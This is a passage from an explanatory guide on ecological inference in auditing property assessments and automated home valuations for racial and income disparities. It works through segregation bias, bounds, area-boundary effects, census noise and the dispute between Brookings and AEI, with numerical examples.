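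More segregation means less bias because when all the owners in an area belong to one group, the area's average is that group's average, and there is no need to guess how it divides between groups. If S were 0.9 in the example, the overall gaps in the four rows would be −10, −9, −8.5 and −7.5, all fairly close to the slope. If S were 0.1, they would be −10, −1, +3.5 and +12.5.

Owen and Grofman (1997), in *Estimating the likelihood of fallacious ecological inference*, used this to defend the regressions that expert witnesses run in US voting-rights cases. They showed that the error is small if voters' behaviour depends only weakly on who lives nearby, or if most voters live in precincts that are nearly all one race, which they thought common in American cities. If precincts' racial shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, S would be a third, and the slope would be off by two-thirds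 of the neighbourhood effect.

A housing auditor in a very segregated county can use the same defence for a claim about the overall gap, but not for one about the owner gap. As S approaches 1, the slope still mixes b and c in full, and there are fewer streets where Black and other owners live side by side that the auditor could use to separate b from c.

When S is low, estimates based on group averages can be badly wrong. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, works through an invented health study of two groups of 100 people, with 40 people exposed to a hazard in the first group and 60 in the second. Exposure raises the risk of illness by 20 percentage points in both groups, but the second group's risk is 40 points higher for some other reason. Comparing the exposed with the unexposed across all 200 people gives a difference of 28 points, somewhat above the true effect.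 A line through the two group averages gives 220 points, which is impossible because two risks cannot differ by more than 100 points.

The formulas above reproduce both numbers. The two groups' exposure rates differ by only 20 points, so S is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. Dividing the 40-point difference in risk by the 20-point difference in exposure gives c = 40 ÷ 0.20 = 200 points. The slope is then 20 + 200 = 220, and the overall gap is 20 + 200 × 0.04 = 28. Webster could see that something had gone wrong because no risk can exceed 100 per cent. A housing auditor may have no such warning, since a wrong figure for a change in assessments can look ordinary.

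### What ends up in the neighbourhood effect

The number c includes any differences among owners of the same race that vary with an area's Black share, whether or not the area causes them.

One source is sorting. People choose where to live, within the limits of what they can afford and who will sell to them, so Black owners in mostly Black areas may differ from Black owners elsewhere. Owen and Grofman suggest that a larger share of Black voters are poor in precincts with more Black voters, and that poorer Black voters may vote differently from richer ones. Similarly, if Black owners in mostly white block groups tend to have newer homes, a reform that lowers the assessments of old homes will appear to favour mostly Black areas even though it ignores location.

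The auditor may also have left out other traits of an area. Say a county starts to account for airport noise, and most of the block groups under the flight path are mostly Black. Every owner there gets a lower assessment, and an auditor who compares areas only by race will attribute the whole reduction to race. An auditor with noise data can compare block groups with equal noise, but this works only if their Black shares still differ. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate this problem using Southern counties. Voting there in the 1960s depended heavily on each county's history of slavery, so an analyst should compare counties where slavery had been equally common in 1860. But those counties also have such similar Black shares that the analyst can learn little from comparing them.

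Finally, the owner gap may change with an area's composition. In some appraisal data, the racial difference changes sign between areas. In the county with four areas, suppose that only Black owners get reductions, which grow with the area's Black share, perhaps because community groups in mostly Black areas help people appeal. Black owners get 5 per cent off in the mixed areas and 10 per cent off in the all-Black area, while other owners get nothing. The area averages are 0, −2.5, −2.5 and −10. A straight line fitted to them again has a slope of −10, but the overall gap is −7.5 and the owner gap in the mixed areas is −5.

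An alert auditor would notice that those four averages lie on a curve, but fitting a curve doesn't solve the problem. Owen and Grofman show that if each group's behaviour changes linearly with composition, the model has four unknowns and the fitted curve provides only three numbers. A straight line would also be ambiguous, because the auditor would see one if composition made no difference to either group or if it made the same large difference to both.

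Ballot records show the same problem in a case where researchers can check the answer. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020 to measure what share of Joe Biden's voters had backed a Republican for Congress. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16 per cent had. A line fitted to precinct totals gave only 9 per cent, and implied that 102 per cent of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican. Across the 63 districts they studied, the supporters of each presidential candidate were least likely to split their votes in precincts where nearly everyone else supported that candidate too. Those precincts have the most influence on the ends of the line, which an analyst extends to estimate how each group voted.

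### Illiteracy in 1930 and the Wallace vote in 1968

Social scientists have known about this problem since at least 1950. That year, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson listed well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates that correlated percentages for areas, although their obvious purpose was to learn about people. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and Robinson used literacy data from the 1930 census to compare those for individuals with those for areas.

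| Correlation with illiteracy, people aged 10 and over | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The second row is better evidence than the first, which people often quote. A correlation measures how closely points cluster around a line, not how steep the line is. Averaging removes the differences between people in the same state, so the correlation across states can be much higher than the correlation across individuals even when the slope is unbiased. The change of sign in the second row is harder to explain away, because a correlation and its slope always have the same sign.

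In Robinson's counts, about 9.9 per cent of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, probably because immigrants had mostly settled outside the South, in states where the native-born population was more literate. In the terms used here, b was positive, and c was negative and larger in magnitude.

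In the 1968 presidential election, for example, George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate on a segregationist platform and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. He did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, as one would expect, but Kuriwaki and McCartan show that he did better in such counties in North Carolina. Someone with only the North Carolina county figures might conclude that Black voters there favoured Wallace more than white voters did.

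A survey taken at the time contradicts that conclusion. Only 0.3 per cent of the Black respondents who said they had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. Scholars of the period concluded instead that white voters had turned to Wallace in reaction to the civil rights laws, and in North Carolina they did so most strongly where they had more Black neighbours. As a result, Wallace's share of the vote can be higher in counties with more Black residents even if none of them vote for him. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of white adults vote for Wallace in a county that is 10 per cent Black, and 40 per cent do in a county that is 40 per cent Black. With no Black votes, he gets the support of 18 per cent of all adults in the first county and 24 per cent in the second.

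Kuriwaki and McCartan caution that the sizes of these slopes partly reflect who voted at all, because they divide Wallace's votes by all adults rather than by votes cast, and Black turnout in the South was about 10 points below white turnout. But low Black turnout can't explain North Carolina's pattern, because a Black adult who didn't vote added nothing to Wallace's total, just like one who voted for another candidate.

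An auditor of a valuation system is in a weaker position than the people who studied Wallace, who had a survey and good reason to think that few Black voters would support a segregationist. Few auditors know enough about how a county's assessments treat neighbours of different races to notice when an area pattern suggests the wrong conclusion about individual homeowners.

### Why more areas do not help

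The national study by Smith and colleagues covers far more block groups than any single county has, which makes its averages more precise but does not show how each group of homeowners fared within a block group. As Cho and Manski point out, every area adds two unknowns, the averages for its two groups, but only one equation. A hundred block groups give 100 equations for 200 unknowns, and 10,000 block groups give 10,000 equations for 20,000 unknowns.

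Assuming that b and c are the same everywhere reduces the number of unknowns to three, but b and c still can't be separated because they appear in every area's equation only as the sum b + c. Data from more areas make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't show how much of it comes from each part. To separate them, the auditor has to assume something about one of them, usually that c is zero, meaning that members of a group fare the same on average wherever they live. Cho and Manski note that the statistician Leo Goodman, after whom the resulting regression is named, set out this condition to show how demanding it was, not to recommend the method.

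If the auditor instead assumes that b is zero, so that neighbours of different races fare alike, the overall gap becomes S times the slope. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the two estimates always differ by this factor of S. With a slope of −10 and an S of 0.5, the first assumption gives a gap of −10 and the second a gap of −5 from the same data, and both estimates could have narrow margins of error.

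A margin of error describes how much an estimate might change with a different sample of areas or homes. It doesn't account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. If the slope goes from −10 ± 4 to −10 ± 0.5, all four rows of the earlier table still fit as well as before.

An estimate with a narrow margin can still be far wrong, as North Carolina's voter register shows. The register records each person's race and party, so estimates can be checked against it. Kuriwaki and McCartan grouped the records of more than five million people into 2,465 precincts, then tried to estimate party registration by race from the precinct totals. The register showed that 73.8 per cent of Black voters and 19.5 per cent of white voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. One widely used method estimated a gap of 72 points. Its figure for Black voters was 85.8 per cent, with a margin of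 about one point either way, which was 12 points too high. A newer method that also took account of each precinct's education, age, income, population density and distance from a city or university reduced the error by about 6 points, but the estimated gap was still much too wide.

Dividing a county into smaller areas can reduce the bias because smaller areas tend to be more racially uniform, which raises S. Having more areas does not raise S by itself, since splitting each area into pieces with the same racial mix would leave S unchanged.

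### Poor areas and poor owners

The same applies to income. Suppose half the owners in a block group have low incomes and assessments there fall by 6 per cent on average. The low-income owners might have had a 12 per cent cut and the others none, or the reverse. The second outcome is plausible where wealthier people have been buying and renovating, since the newcomers may be quicker to appeal.

In *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, Morgenstern (1995) distinguishes the effect on health of living in a poor area from the effect of being poor. To estimate the effect of the area, a researcher needs to compare people with similar incomes in different areas, which requires data on individuals.

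Median household income adds another problem, because it doesn't show how many owners are poor. A median of $50,000 could describe a block group where nearly every household earns about that much, or one where a third earn under $20,000. The auditor then knows neither the share of owners who are poor nor their average outcome, and so can't even apply the accounting identity.

The same formulas apply when the area's mean income replaces its Black share. The area slope is b + c, where b now describes how outcomes change with an owner's own income and c describes how they change with the neighbourhood's mean income. The slope across individual owners is b + c × S, where S is the variance of the area means divided by the variance of individual incomes. Robinson noted that the mathematics holds for means and approximately for medians.

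S is probably lower for income than for race in most segregated cities, because people on the same street can earn very different amounts. The bias could therefore be larger for income. Suppose the change in assessments rises by one percentage point for every extra $10,000 in a block group's mean income, so that poorer areas do better. An auditor who read this as a fact about individual owners would expect someone earning $40,000 to do 6 points better than someone earning $100,000. If the pattern is entirely a neighbourhood effect and S is 0.15, the average difference between two such owners is 0.9 points.

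Income also creates a difficulty that race, as a yes-or-no variable, does not. Webster shows that if an outcome doesn't change in a straight line with a person's circumstances, the average outcome in an area will generally differ from the outcome for a person with average circumstances. Suppose an exemption takes 20 per cent off the taxable value of any home whose owner earns less than $40,000, and two block groups both have a mean owner income of $60,000. In the first, every owner earns $60,000, so nobody qualifies. In the second, half the owners earn $30,000 and half earn $90,000, so half qualify and the average reduction is 10 per cent. The difference comes only from how income is distributed among the owners, but an auditor comparing the two areas might attribute it to something else about the second neighbourhood.

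## Choosing neighbourhood measures and checking how they change the result

An auditor who compares areas has to decide whose race and income to count, where to draw the boundaries, how much to trust the published figures and which homes to include. Each choice can change the size of a disparity, and some can reverse it. The auditor can check most of these choices easily by swapping in another measure and rerunning the comparison.

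### Residents, owners or sellers

A block group might have 400 households of equal size, half of them owners and half tenants. If 200 of the households are Black and 40 of those own their homes, Black households make up 50 per cent of the area's residents but only 20 per cent of its homeowners.

Suppose assessments fall by 4 per cent in a block group where 50 per cent of residents and 20 per cent of owners are Black, and stay the same in an area with no Black residents. A straight line through the two areas implies an 8 per cent cut for an all-Black area if the auditor counts residents, and a 20 per cent cut if the auditor counts owners. Suppose assessments also fall by 6 per cent in a third block group, where 30 per cent of residents and 35 per cent of owners are Black. This area has a larger cut than the first, with a lower Black share of residents but a higher Black share of owners.

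The 2020 census has the best table for owners' race, which counts owner-occupied homes by the race of the householder (the person in whose name the home is owned or rented) down to single blocks. The American Community Survey gives the race and incomes of owners in each tract, but none of its standard tables combines race, income and ownership, so they don't show, for example, how many Black owners in a tract earn under $40,000. The Census Bureau publishes fewer such breakdowns for block groups, so an auditor has to check what a given release includes. The census and the survey also both leave out landlords, who pay the property tax on rented houses.

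Audits that compare estimated values with sale prices involve another group, recent sellers, whom no census table describes. Where long-standing Black owners are selling to white buyers, most sellers could be Black even if most of the remaining owners are not. Which group matters depends on the harm, since a low estimate on a property website hurts the seller, while a high assessment hurts whoever owns the home that year.

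Published audits don't always make clear whether their racial measures cover only homeowners or all households. Zhu and colleagues describe their data as the share of Black and white homeowners in each tract, but they define a majority-Black tract as one where more than half of households are Black, and those households may include tenants.

### Whose income a median describes

Suppose a block group has 100 owner households earning between $80,000 and $120,000 and 300 tenant households earning between $25,000 and $45,000. The median household income is below $45,000, which is less than any owner earns. If all the tenants live in recently opened apartments, the median was about $100,000 before they moved in. The area would have changed from high-income to low-income in the data without any owner's income changing, and a later cut in its assessments would look like help for a low-income neighbourhood.

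Counts of households by income bracket help somewhat. For block groups, the survey uses 16 brackets, from under $10,000 to $200,000 or more. If incomes fall into two clusters with almost nothing between them, the counts show that split, which means the median describes only one cluster. They don't show which cluster owns the houses. For that, the auditor needs the tract tables on owners' incomes. A useful check is to sort the same tracts twice, by the median income of all households and by the median income of owners, and see whether the audit result changes.

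### Where the boundaries fall

Geographers use the term "modifiable areal unit problem" for the way an association can change when someone groups the same people into different areas. The change may come from using larger or smaller areas, or from redrawing areas of the same size. Here are four neighbouring blocks, each with 100 owners:

| Block | Black share of owners | Average assessment ratio |
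| --- | --- | --- |
| North-west | 0% | 0.90 |
| North-east | 40% | 1.20 |
| South-west | 60% | 0.90 |
| South-east | 100% | 1.10 |

If the boundary runs east to west, the northern area is 20 per cent Black with an average ratio of 1.05, and the southern area is 80 per cent Black with a ratio of 1.00, so the area with more Black owners has the lower ratio. If the boundary runs north to south, the western area is 30 per cent Black with a ratio of 0.90, and the eastern area is 70 per cent Black with a ratio of 1.15, so the association reverses. The racial shares differ mainly between north and south, while the ratios differ mainly between east and west, perhaps because the county ignores noise from a road on the eastern side.

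Something similar happened in a dispute over a study by Redfin, a property brokerage, which compared similar homes in neighbourhoods of different racial make-up. Redfin used ZIP codes, postal areas that are often much larger than tracts. Peter (2022), a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), looked up the tracts of the two Atlanta homes in testimony to Congress titled *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*.

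| Atlanta home | Black share, ZIP code | Black share, tract | Median household income, ZIP code | Median household income, tract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold for $300,000 | 54.1% | 23.6% | $52,245 | $103,385 |
| Sold for $412,000 | 17.1% | 18.5% | $58,658 | $66,425 |

By ZIP code, the cheaper of the two homes is in a majority-Black and slightly poorer area, but by tract, its area is much richer than the other home's and has a similar Black share. In contrast, the racial difference in Redfin's Chicago pair was nearly as large by tract as by ZIP code, although the gap in median income shrank from about $59,000 to $23,000.

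Combining data for areas of different sizes can cause errors that are harder to spot. AEI's table gives the cheaper Atlanta home's tract an average credit score of 650.0, the same as its ZIP code's. The researchers had scores by ZIP code and applied them to tracts, so a tract with twice the ZIP code's median income got the same score.

Smaller areas are useful because they usually mix fewer kinds of owner, but their figures become less reliable as the areas shrink. Liu's result for Cook County barely changed when blocks replaced block groups.

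### How much noise the figures carry

The Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with each survey estimate, and the true figure should fall within that margin about nine times in ten. Few households in any one block group answer the survey, so a Black share of 45 per cent might have a margin of 16 points either way, which is a standard error of about 10 points.

Random error in the share flattens the slope that an auditor measures across areas:

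measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

Sampling error in the estimated shares shrinks the slope by a factor of V ÷ (V + E), where V is the variance of the true shares across areas and E is the variance of the sampling error. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 25 points and the standard error is 10, the factor is 625 ÷ 725, or 0.86, and a true slope of −10 appears as −8.6. If the areas are more alike, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the factor is 0.5 and the slope appears as −5. Comparing only similar areas can therefore make a real disparity seem to disappear, because sampling error accounts for more of the variation in their estimated shares.

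Noise has more complicated effects when the auditor adjusts the race estimate for income. If the income figures are noisy, the adjustment is incomplete and part of income's effect stays in the race estimate. One check is to redraw every area's figures at random within their margins of error a few hundred times and see how much the result changes.

Pooling five years of answers also hides change. An area whose Black share of owners fell steadily from 60 to 40 per cent appears as about 50 per cent. In *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration*, Ranade (2026) used an index of observed rents because the survey's 2019–2023 average merged the pandemic dip in rents with the surge that followed.

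Consecutive five-year estimates share four of their five years, so they are a poor guide to recent change. Zhu and colleagues controlled for whether a poor tract's income, relative to its metropolitan area's, had risen by at least 10 percentage points within a year. If they compared consecutive survey releases, a real rise that large would require the newest year's figure to be about 50 points higher than that of the year it replaced. Some of the tracts they classed as gentrifying may just have had an unusual set of respondents.

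The full census has no sampling error, but the Census Bureau added random noise to its 2020 counts to protect respondents' privacy. In a block with 20 owners, 4 of them Black, an error of up to 3 in the number of Black owners could put the published Black share anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent. The same error in a block group with 400 owners would change the share by less than one percentage point. The Bureau advises users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions. It also estimates that the 2020 census had a net undercount of about 3.3 per cent for Black residents.

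### Homes without a sale price

A valuation can be checked against a sale price only if the home sold. In the Atlanta and Memphis data that Zhu and colleagues used, about 8.8 per cent of homes in majority-Black tracts and 7.5 per cent in majority-white tracts sold in a year, so more than nine in ten homes in each group went unchecked.

The kind of sale can also affect the measured error. For the average home in the majority-Black group, distressed sales, such as foreclosures, made up 15.7 per cent of neighbourhood sales, compared with 5.0 per cent in the majority-white group. Suppose a bank sells a $130,000 home for $100,000 to sell it quickly. An AVM that correctly estimated its ordinary market value at $130,000 would be wrong by 30 per cent. If every distressed sale were like this and the model valued all other homes perfectly, the average error would be 4.7 per cent in the first group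 and 1.5 per cent in the second. In the regression that Zhu and colleagues ran, a neighbourhood's share of distressed sales made no detectable difference, but this share doesn't identify which homes were sold under pressure. An auditor with the sale records can exclude those homes and see how the result changes.

In *A Response to the Recommendations of the PAVE Working Group*, a reply to a federal task force on appraisal bias, Pinto and Peter (2022) point out that the government's published appraisal statistics cover only purchases, because they compare appraisals with agreed prices. Refinancing involves no agreed price, so the statistics leave it out, even though nearly all the news stories that had prompted concern about appraisal bias were about owners refinancing.

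### Why two audits of AVMs disagree

The study by Zhu and colleagues continued work that the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, published in 2020. Both found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Veros, which measured something different, found no such pattern in its own model.

In the Urban Institute's analysis of Atlanta and Memphis, the average error in dollars, ignoring its direction, was generally smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. But as a percentage of the sale price in 2018, it was larger, at 36.3 per cent compared with 13.8 per cent. The average home sold for about $128,000 in majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,000 in majority-white ones, so a $20,000 error is nearly 16 per cent of the lower price but 6 per cent of the higher one.

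Zhu and colleagues then used a regression on 62,609 sales to see how much of the percentage gap remained after adjustments. The gap was 21.0 points when they adjusted only for county, 4.8 points when they added the home's price, and 3.5 points when they also added exterior condition and several neighbourhood features. The 21-point gap is how much less reliable estimates were, in proportion to price, for people in majority-Black areas. The smaller gaps are between homes that sold for similar amounts. However, adjusting for price may have removed too much of the gap, because price is also the denominator of the error. A home that happens to sell cheaply gets both a low price and a high percentage error.

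The mean also gives great weight to extreme cases. If nine homes have errors of 10 per cent and one has an error of 300 per cent, the mean is 39 per cent and the median is 10 per cent. Veros reported medians, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Veros, as described by National Mortgage News |
| --- | --- | --- |
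| Model tested | An unnamed vendor's | Veros's own |
| Places | Counties around Atlanta and Memphis | 50 ZIP codes in Chicago |
| Areas compared | Majority-Black and majority-white tracts | ZIP codes of different racial make-up |
| Error measure | Mean absolute error, as a percentage of price | Median absolute error |
| Other factors considered | Price, exterior condition, neighbourhood income, turnover and others | Age and size of homes, share of homes sold |
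| Result | 3.5 points higher in majority-Black tracts | No significant difference |

GlobeSt's account of Veros's study mentions the 15 per cent error threshold instead of medians. A fixed percentage threshold is also harder to meet for cheap homes. A $20,000 error would exceed it on a $128,000 home but not on a $329,000 one, so finding no racial pattern on that measure would be a fairly good result.

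Both audits may be right. Veros's model may be better, and its research economist Reena Agrawal suggested to National Mortgage News that the results differed because the models did. But medians would also hide a small number of very large errors in Black neighbourhoods, and ZIP codes can hide racial differences within them, as in Atlanta. A test with only 50 areas may also miss a modest gap. The estimates were "one basis point or less", and a basis point is 0.01 of a percentage point. If that was the change for each extra percentage point in the Black share of residents, the gap between an area with no Black residents and an all-Black one could still reach one percentage point.

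Veros sells the model it tested. The Urban Institute had no such stake, but it concluded that condition data help, using exterior condition ratings from a company that sells that kind of data. Outsiders can't easily repeat the Urban Institute's test because the study doesn't name the AVM's vendor. Calculating both error measures for both models on the same homes would settle most of the disagreement.

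Pinto and Peter raised other objections to the institute's earlier finding of a 3.5-point gap. They argued that a home's exterior can look much better or worse than its interior, and that first-time buyers, who are more common in areas with fewer white residents, overbid by about 1 per cent. Overbidding that small can't explain much of the gap, but interior condition might. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between exterior and interior problems in a national housing survey, so an aerial photograph would still miss much of the difference in interior condition between homes.

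### Large errors and low estimates

An undervaluation can't exceed 100 per cent of the price, while an overvaluation has no limit, so the most extreme percentage errors are all overvaluations. Larger errors therefore don't imply low estimates, and Zhu and colleagues found larger errors without finding low estimates.

Later accounts don't always keep this distinction. Ranade cites the Urban Institute's 2020 report as finding that AVMs "systematically undervalue" homes in Black-majority neighbourhoods, and attributes the pattern to discrimination in the training data. But the summary of that report in MReport, a mortgage trade publication, describes larger errors relative to price and a warning that AVMs could reinforce past undervaluation. Other accounts do keep the distinction. *To Err Is Automated*, by Neal, Perry and Zhu, refers to "larger percent errors", and Tech Policy Press' *AI in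 Property Valuation* notes that AVMs overvalue homes in communities of colour as often as they undervalue them.

### Adjusting for an area's income

Two think tanks, Brookings and AEI, have long argued over attempts to separate race from income using only area-level data. Their argument is about market prices, but auditors try to separate the two in the same way when they study a valuation system's errors.

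In *The Devaluation of Assets in Black Neighborhoods*, Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger (2018) compared home values across tracts in US metropolitan areas. After adjusting for 23 features of the homes and neighbourhoods, they found that homes were worth about 23 per cent less where half the residents were Black than where none were. They deliberately left out residents' incomes because people from elsewhere can also buy homes in a neighbourhood. They reasoned that adjusting for income would instead test whether homes were affordable to the people already there. Adding median household income and education reduced the gap only from 22.7 to 21.7 per cent.

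AEI's researchers got the data and code from Brookings and added two measures, the average credit score in the area and the share of home-purchase loans that went to a single adult borrower.

| Added to the 23 original controls | Gap in list price per square foot | Gap in owners' own estimates of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −21.8% | −22.3% |
| Single-borrower share | −14.6% | −13.7% |
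| Credit score | −5.1% | −12.8% |
| Both | −1.9% | −7.6% |

Using credit scores for smaller postal areas changed the gap in list prices to +0.3 per cent. These finer scores date from November 2021, while the prices are from 2012 to 2016, yet Peter treats the scores as simply better. The confidence interval printed beside the +0.3 per cent estimate doesn't contain that estimate, and is identical to the one for the −5.1 per cent estimate.

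Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* replied that the credit score is proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect it, and reported gaps of 15 to 29 per cent with other controls. It also found that adjusting for income and education shrank the gap for Hispanic neighbourhoods from 15 to 3 per cent, but the gap for Black neighbourhoods only from 28 to 23 per cent.

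AEI's best evidence comes from tracts that were less than 1 per cent Black. Even with the 23 controls, homes there were worth 35 per cent less where the median income was 75 per cent of the metropolitan figure than where it was 200 per cent. The original controls clearly leave out something related to class, so the full 23 per cent can't safely be attributed to racial bias, though racial bias could still account for part of it. The Black share of residents had a correlation of −0.67 with average credit scores, compared with −0.41 with median income. Discrimination may itself have lowered the credit scores, so adjusting for them could remove some of the effect that the researchers were trying to measure.

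Neither side adjusted for owners' incomes. The credit score measure covers everyone in the area with a score, and median household income includes tenants. Suppose two areas each have 100 owners and 100 tenant households, and homes sell for four times the typical owner's income.

| | Owners' income | Tenants' income | Area's average income | Home price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly Black area | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
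| Mostly white area | $80,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $320,000 |

Adjusting for the area's average income leaves the whole $120,000 price difference unexplained, so a researcher might attribute it to race when it comes from owners' incomes. The adjustment can also make a racial discount look like an effect of poverty. This can happen if owners in both areas earn $60,000 but buyers pay a fifth less in the mostly Black area, where poorer tenants lower the average income.

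Using owners' average income would fix this example, but it would still hide income differences between owners in the same area. In a tract where owners earn $70,000 on average, Black owners might average $50,000 and other owners $80,000. Similarly, an auditor can't use an area's average assessment to distinguish a gap between owners from a neighbourhood effect.

People describing the dispute often write as if the researchers had compared individuals. American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data* reported that AEI had compared "low socioeconomic borrowers and high socioeconomic borrowers" in nearly all-white areas, when AEI had compared tracts. The Brookings estimate of $156 billion in lost value for majority-Black neighbourhoods can be misread in a similar way. About 5 million residents of those neighbourhoods aren't Black, and according to Perry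 and colleagues, only 41 per cent of the Black metropolitan population lives there. The proportion is lower still among recent buyers. In 2019 loan records, AEI found that 23 per cent of Black borrowers with incomes between 60 and 120 per cent of the area median bought in majority-Black tracts, as did 13 per cent of those with higher incomes.

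## Bounding and estimating group differences from area averages

An auditor who has only area data has to make assumptions to say how Black owners fared, and the available methods differ mainly in how much they assume. Bounds require little more than correct counts, but they are usually wide. Regression gives a single figure, but it relies on a condition that often fails to hold for valuation systems.

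### Bounds from arithmetic alone

Suppose a county has over-assessed 30 of a block group's 100 homes by more than 10 per cent, and Black owners hold 40 of the 100. Black owners could hold all 30 over-assessed homes, which would make their rate 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. They could also hold none, because all 30 could be among the other 60 homes. The rate for Black owners is therefore between 0 and 75 per cent.

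If Black owners hold 90 of the homes, the range is much narrower. The other 10 owners can hold at most 10 of the over-assessed homes, so Black owners must hold at least 20. Their over-assessment rate is between 20 and 30 out of 90, or 22 to 33 per cent.

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method in 1953. If x is the Black share of owners and y is the share of homes over-assessed, then:

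lowest rate for Black owners = (y − (1 − x)) ÷ x, or 0 if that is negative

highest rate for Black owners = y ÷ x, or 1 if that is greater than 1

The range for the gap between groups can be wide even when the range for one group is narrow. In the block group with 90 Black owners, any number of the other 10 owners could be over-assessed, so the gap could be anywhere from −78 to +33 percentage points.

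To get bounds for a county, the auditor adds up the lowest and highest counts across its block groups. Take a county with four areas of 100 homes each:

| Black share of owners | Homes over-assessed | Of these, owned by Black owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 to 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 to 30 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

Between 40 and 100 of the county's 200 Black owners (20 to 50 per cent) are over-assessed. The other owners hold the rest of the 120 over-assessed homes, so their rate is between 10 and 40 per cent. The rate for Black owners could be from 20 percentage points lower to 40 points higher than the rate for other owners, so the data can't show which group is over-assessed more often.

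McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, note that the ranges for different groups almost always overlap in practice. Moon (2024), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, found very wide ranges in an empirical illustration and suggests that researchers with only aggregate data may have to make strong assumptions.

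The bounds also depend on an accurate figure for each group's share of owners. If the published figure for the block group is 90 Black owners but the true number is 80, the correct range is 12.5 to 37.5 per cent, not 22 to 33.

### Bounding an average change in dollars

The formula works because a rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, but a change in dollars has no such limits. If assessments in a block group fall by $4,000 on average and 90 of the 100 owners are Black, the other 10 owners' assessments could in principle have risen by $1 million each, in which case the Black owners' assessments would have fallen by about $116,000 on average.

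The auditor therefore has to state a range that each group's average change must lie within. With a range of −$20,000 to +$10,000, the average change for the 90 Black owners is between −$5,556 and −$2,222. With a range of −$50,000 to +$50,000, it is between −$10,000 and +$1,111, so the data no longer show that Black owners got a reduction. The auditor has to justify the range with information other than the averages. For example, a state cap on annual increases can supply the upper limit.

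Auditors of assessments can often narrow this range, because the county's file lists the change for every home, though not the owner's race. Suppose 50 of the 100 assessments fell by $8,000 and the other 50 stayed the same. The average change for the 90 Black owners must then lie between the average of the 90 lowest changes (−$4,444) and the average of the 90 highest (−$3,556). If only 40 of the owners are Black, the range is −$8,000 to $0, which is still very wide.

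This works for changes in assessments because every home has one. It works less well for assessment ratios, since only homes that sold have a ratio and the auditor rarely knows how many of the sellers were Black.

### Assuming only a direction

An auditor can narrow the bounds without claiming to know the size of anything. Two results that Elzayn and colleagues prove can be combined into one formula:

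overall gap = S × area slope + (1 − S) × average owner gap

S is again the degree of segregation, from 0 to 1, and the area slope weights each area by its number of homes. The average owner gap gives the most weight to areas that are half Black and none to areas where all the owners belong to one group. The formula is exact even if the area averages don't lie on a straight line.

We can calculate S and the slope from area data, so only the average owner gap is unknown. In the county with four areas, the slope is 20 points and S is 0.5, so the overall gap is 10 points plus half the average owner gap.

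Elzayn and colleagues' method, monotone ecological inference, uses assumptions only about the direction of differences. One assumption is that, on average, Black owners are over-assessed at least as often as their neighbours. Another is that owners of the same race are over-assessed at least as often in areas with larger Black shares as in areas with smaller ones. The auditor can also assume the opposite of either one.

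| Assumption | Overall gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | −20 to +40 |
| Average owner gap is zero or positive | +10 to +40 |
| Average owner gap is zero or negative | −20 to +10 |
| Neighbourhood effect is zero or positive | −20 to +20 |
| Neighbourhood effect is zero or negative | +20 to +40 |
| Both have the same sign, whichever it is | +10 to +20 |

The assumption in the last row, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement, is the most useful. The auditor doesn't have to specify whether the two effects are positive or negative, because the line slopes up here and two negative effects would make it slope down. One end of the range is the group difference if neighbours fare alike whatever their group, and the other is the difference if each group fares the same in every area.

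The researchers tried this on Covid vaccination, using the share of residents vaccinated by the end of 2021 and the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote in 3,115 US counties. Without further assumptions, the vaccination rate among Republicans could have been anywhere from 77.4 percentage points below to 52.8 points above the rate among everyone else. When they assumed contextual reinforcement, the range narrowed to between 47.9 and 5.5 points below.

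To check the assumption, they matched health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans in this sample were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and members of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. These results support the assumption about direction, although the matched sample may not represent the country. They don't show that the true gap lies inside the final range, because no large representative data set records both party and vaccination.

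There is some evidence that contextual reinforcement holds for property assessments. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic residents of the United States bear a 10 to 13 per cent higher property tax burden for the same public services. Just over half of the disparity arises between neighbourhoods and the rest within them. The paper also reports that appeals and their results differ by race.

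The assumption is harder to defend for a reform. Adding census data to a model may lower assessments in areas with more Black owners, while unequal appeals raise Black owners' assessments relative to their neighbours'. The neighbourhood effect on the change would then be negative and the owner gap positive. With a slope of −10 and an S of 0.5, the overall gap could be −5 or any higher value, so the auditor couldn't tell which group gained more.

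### Ecological regression and King's method

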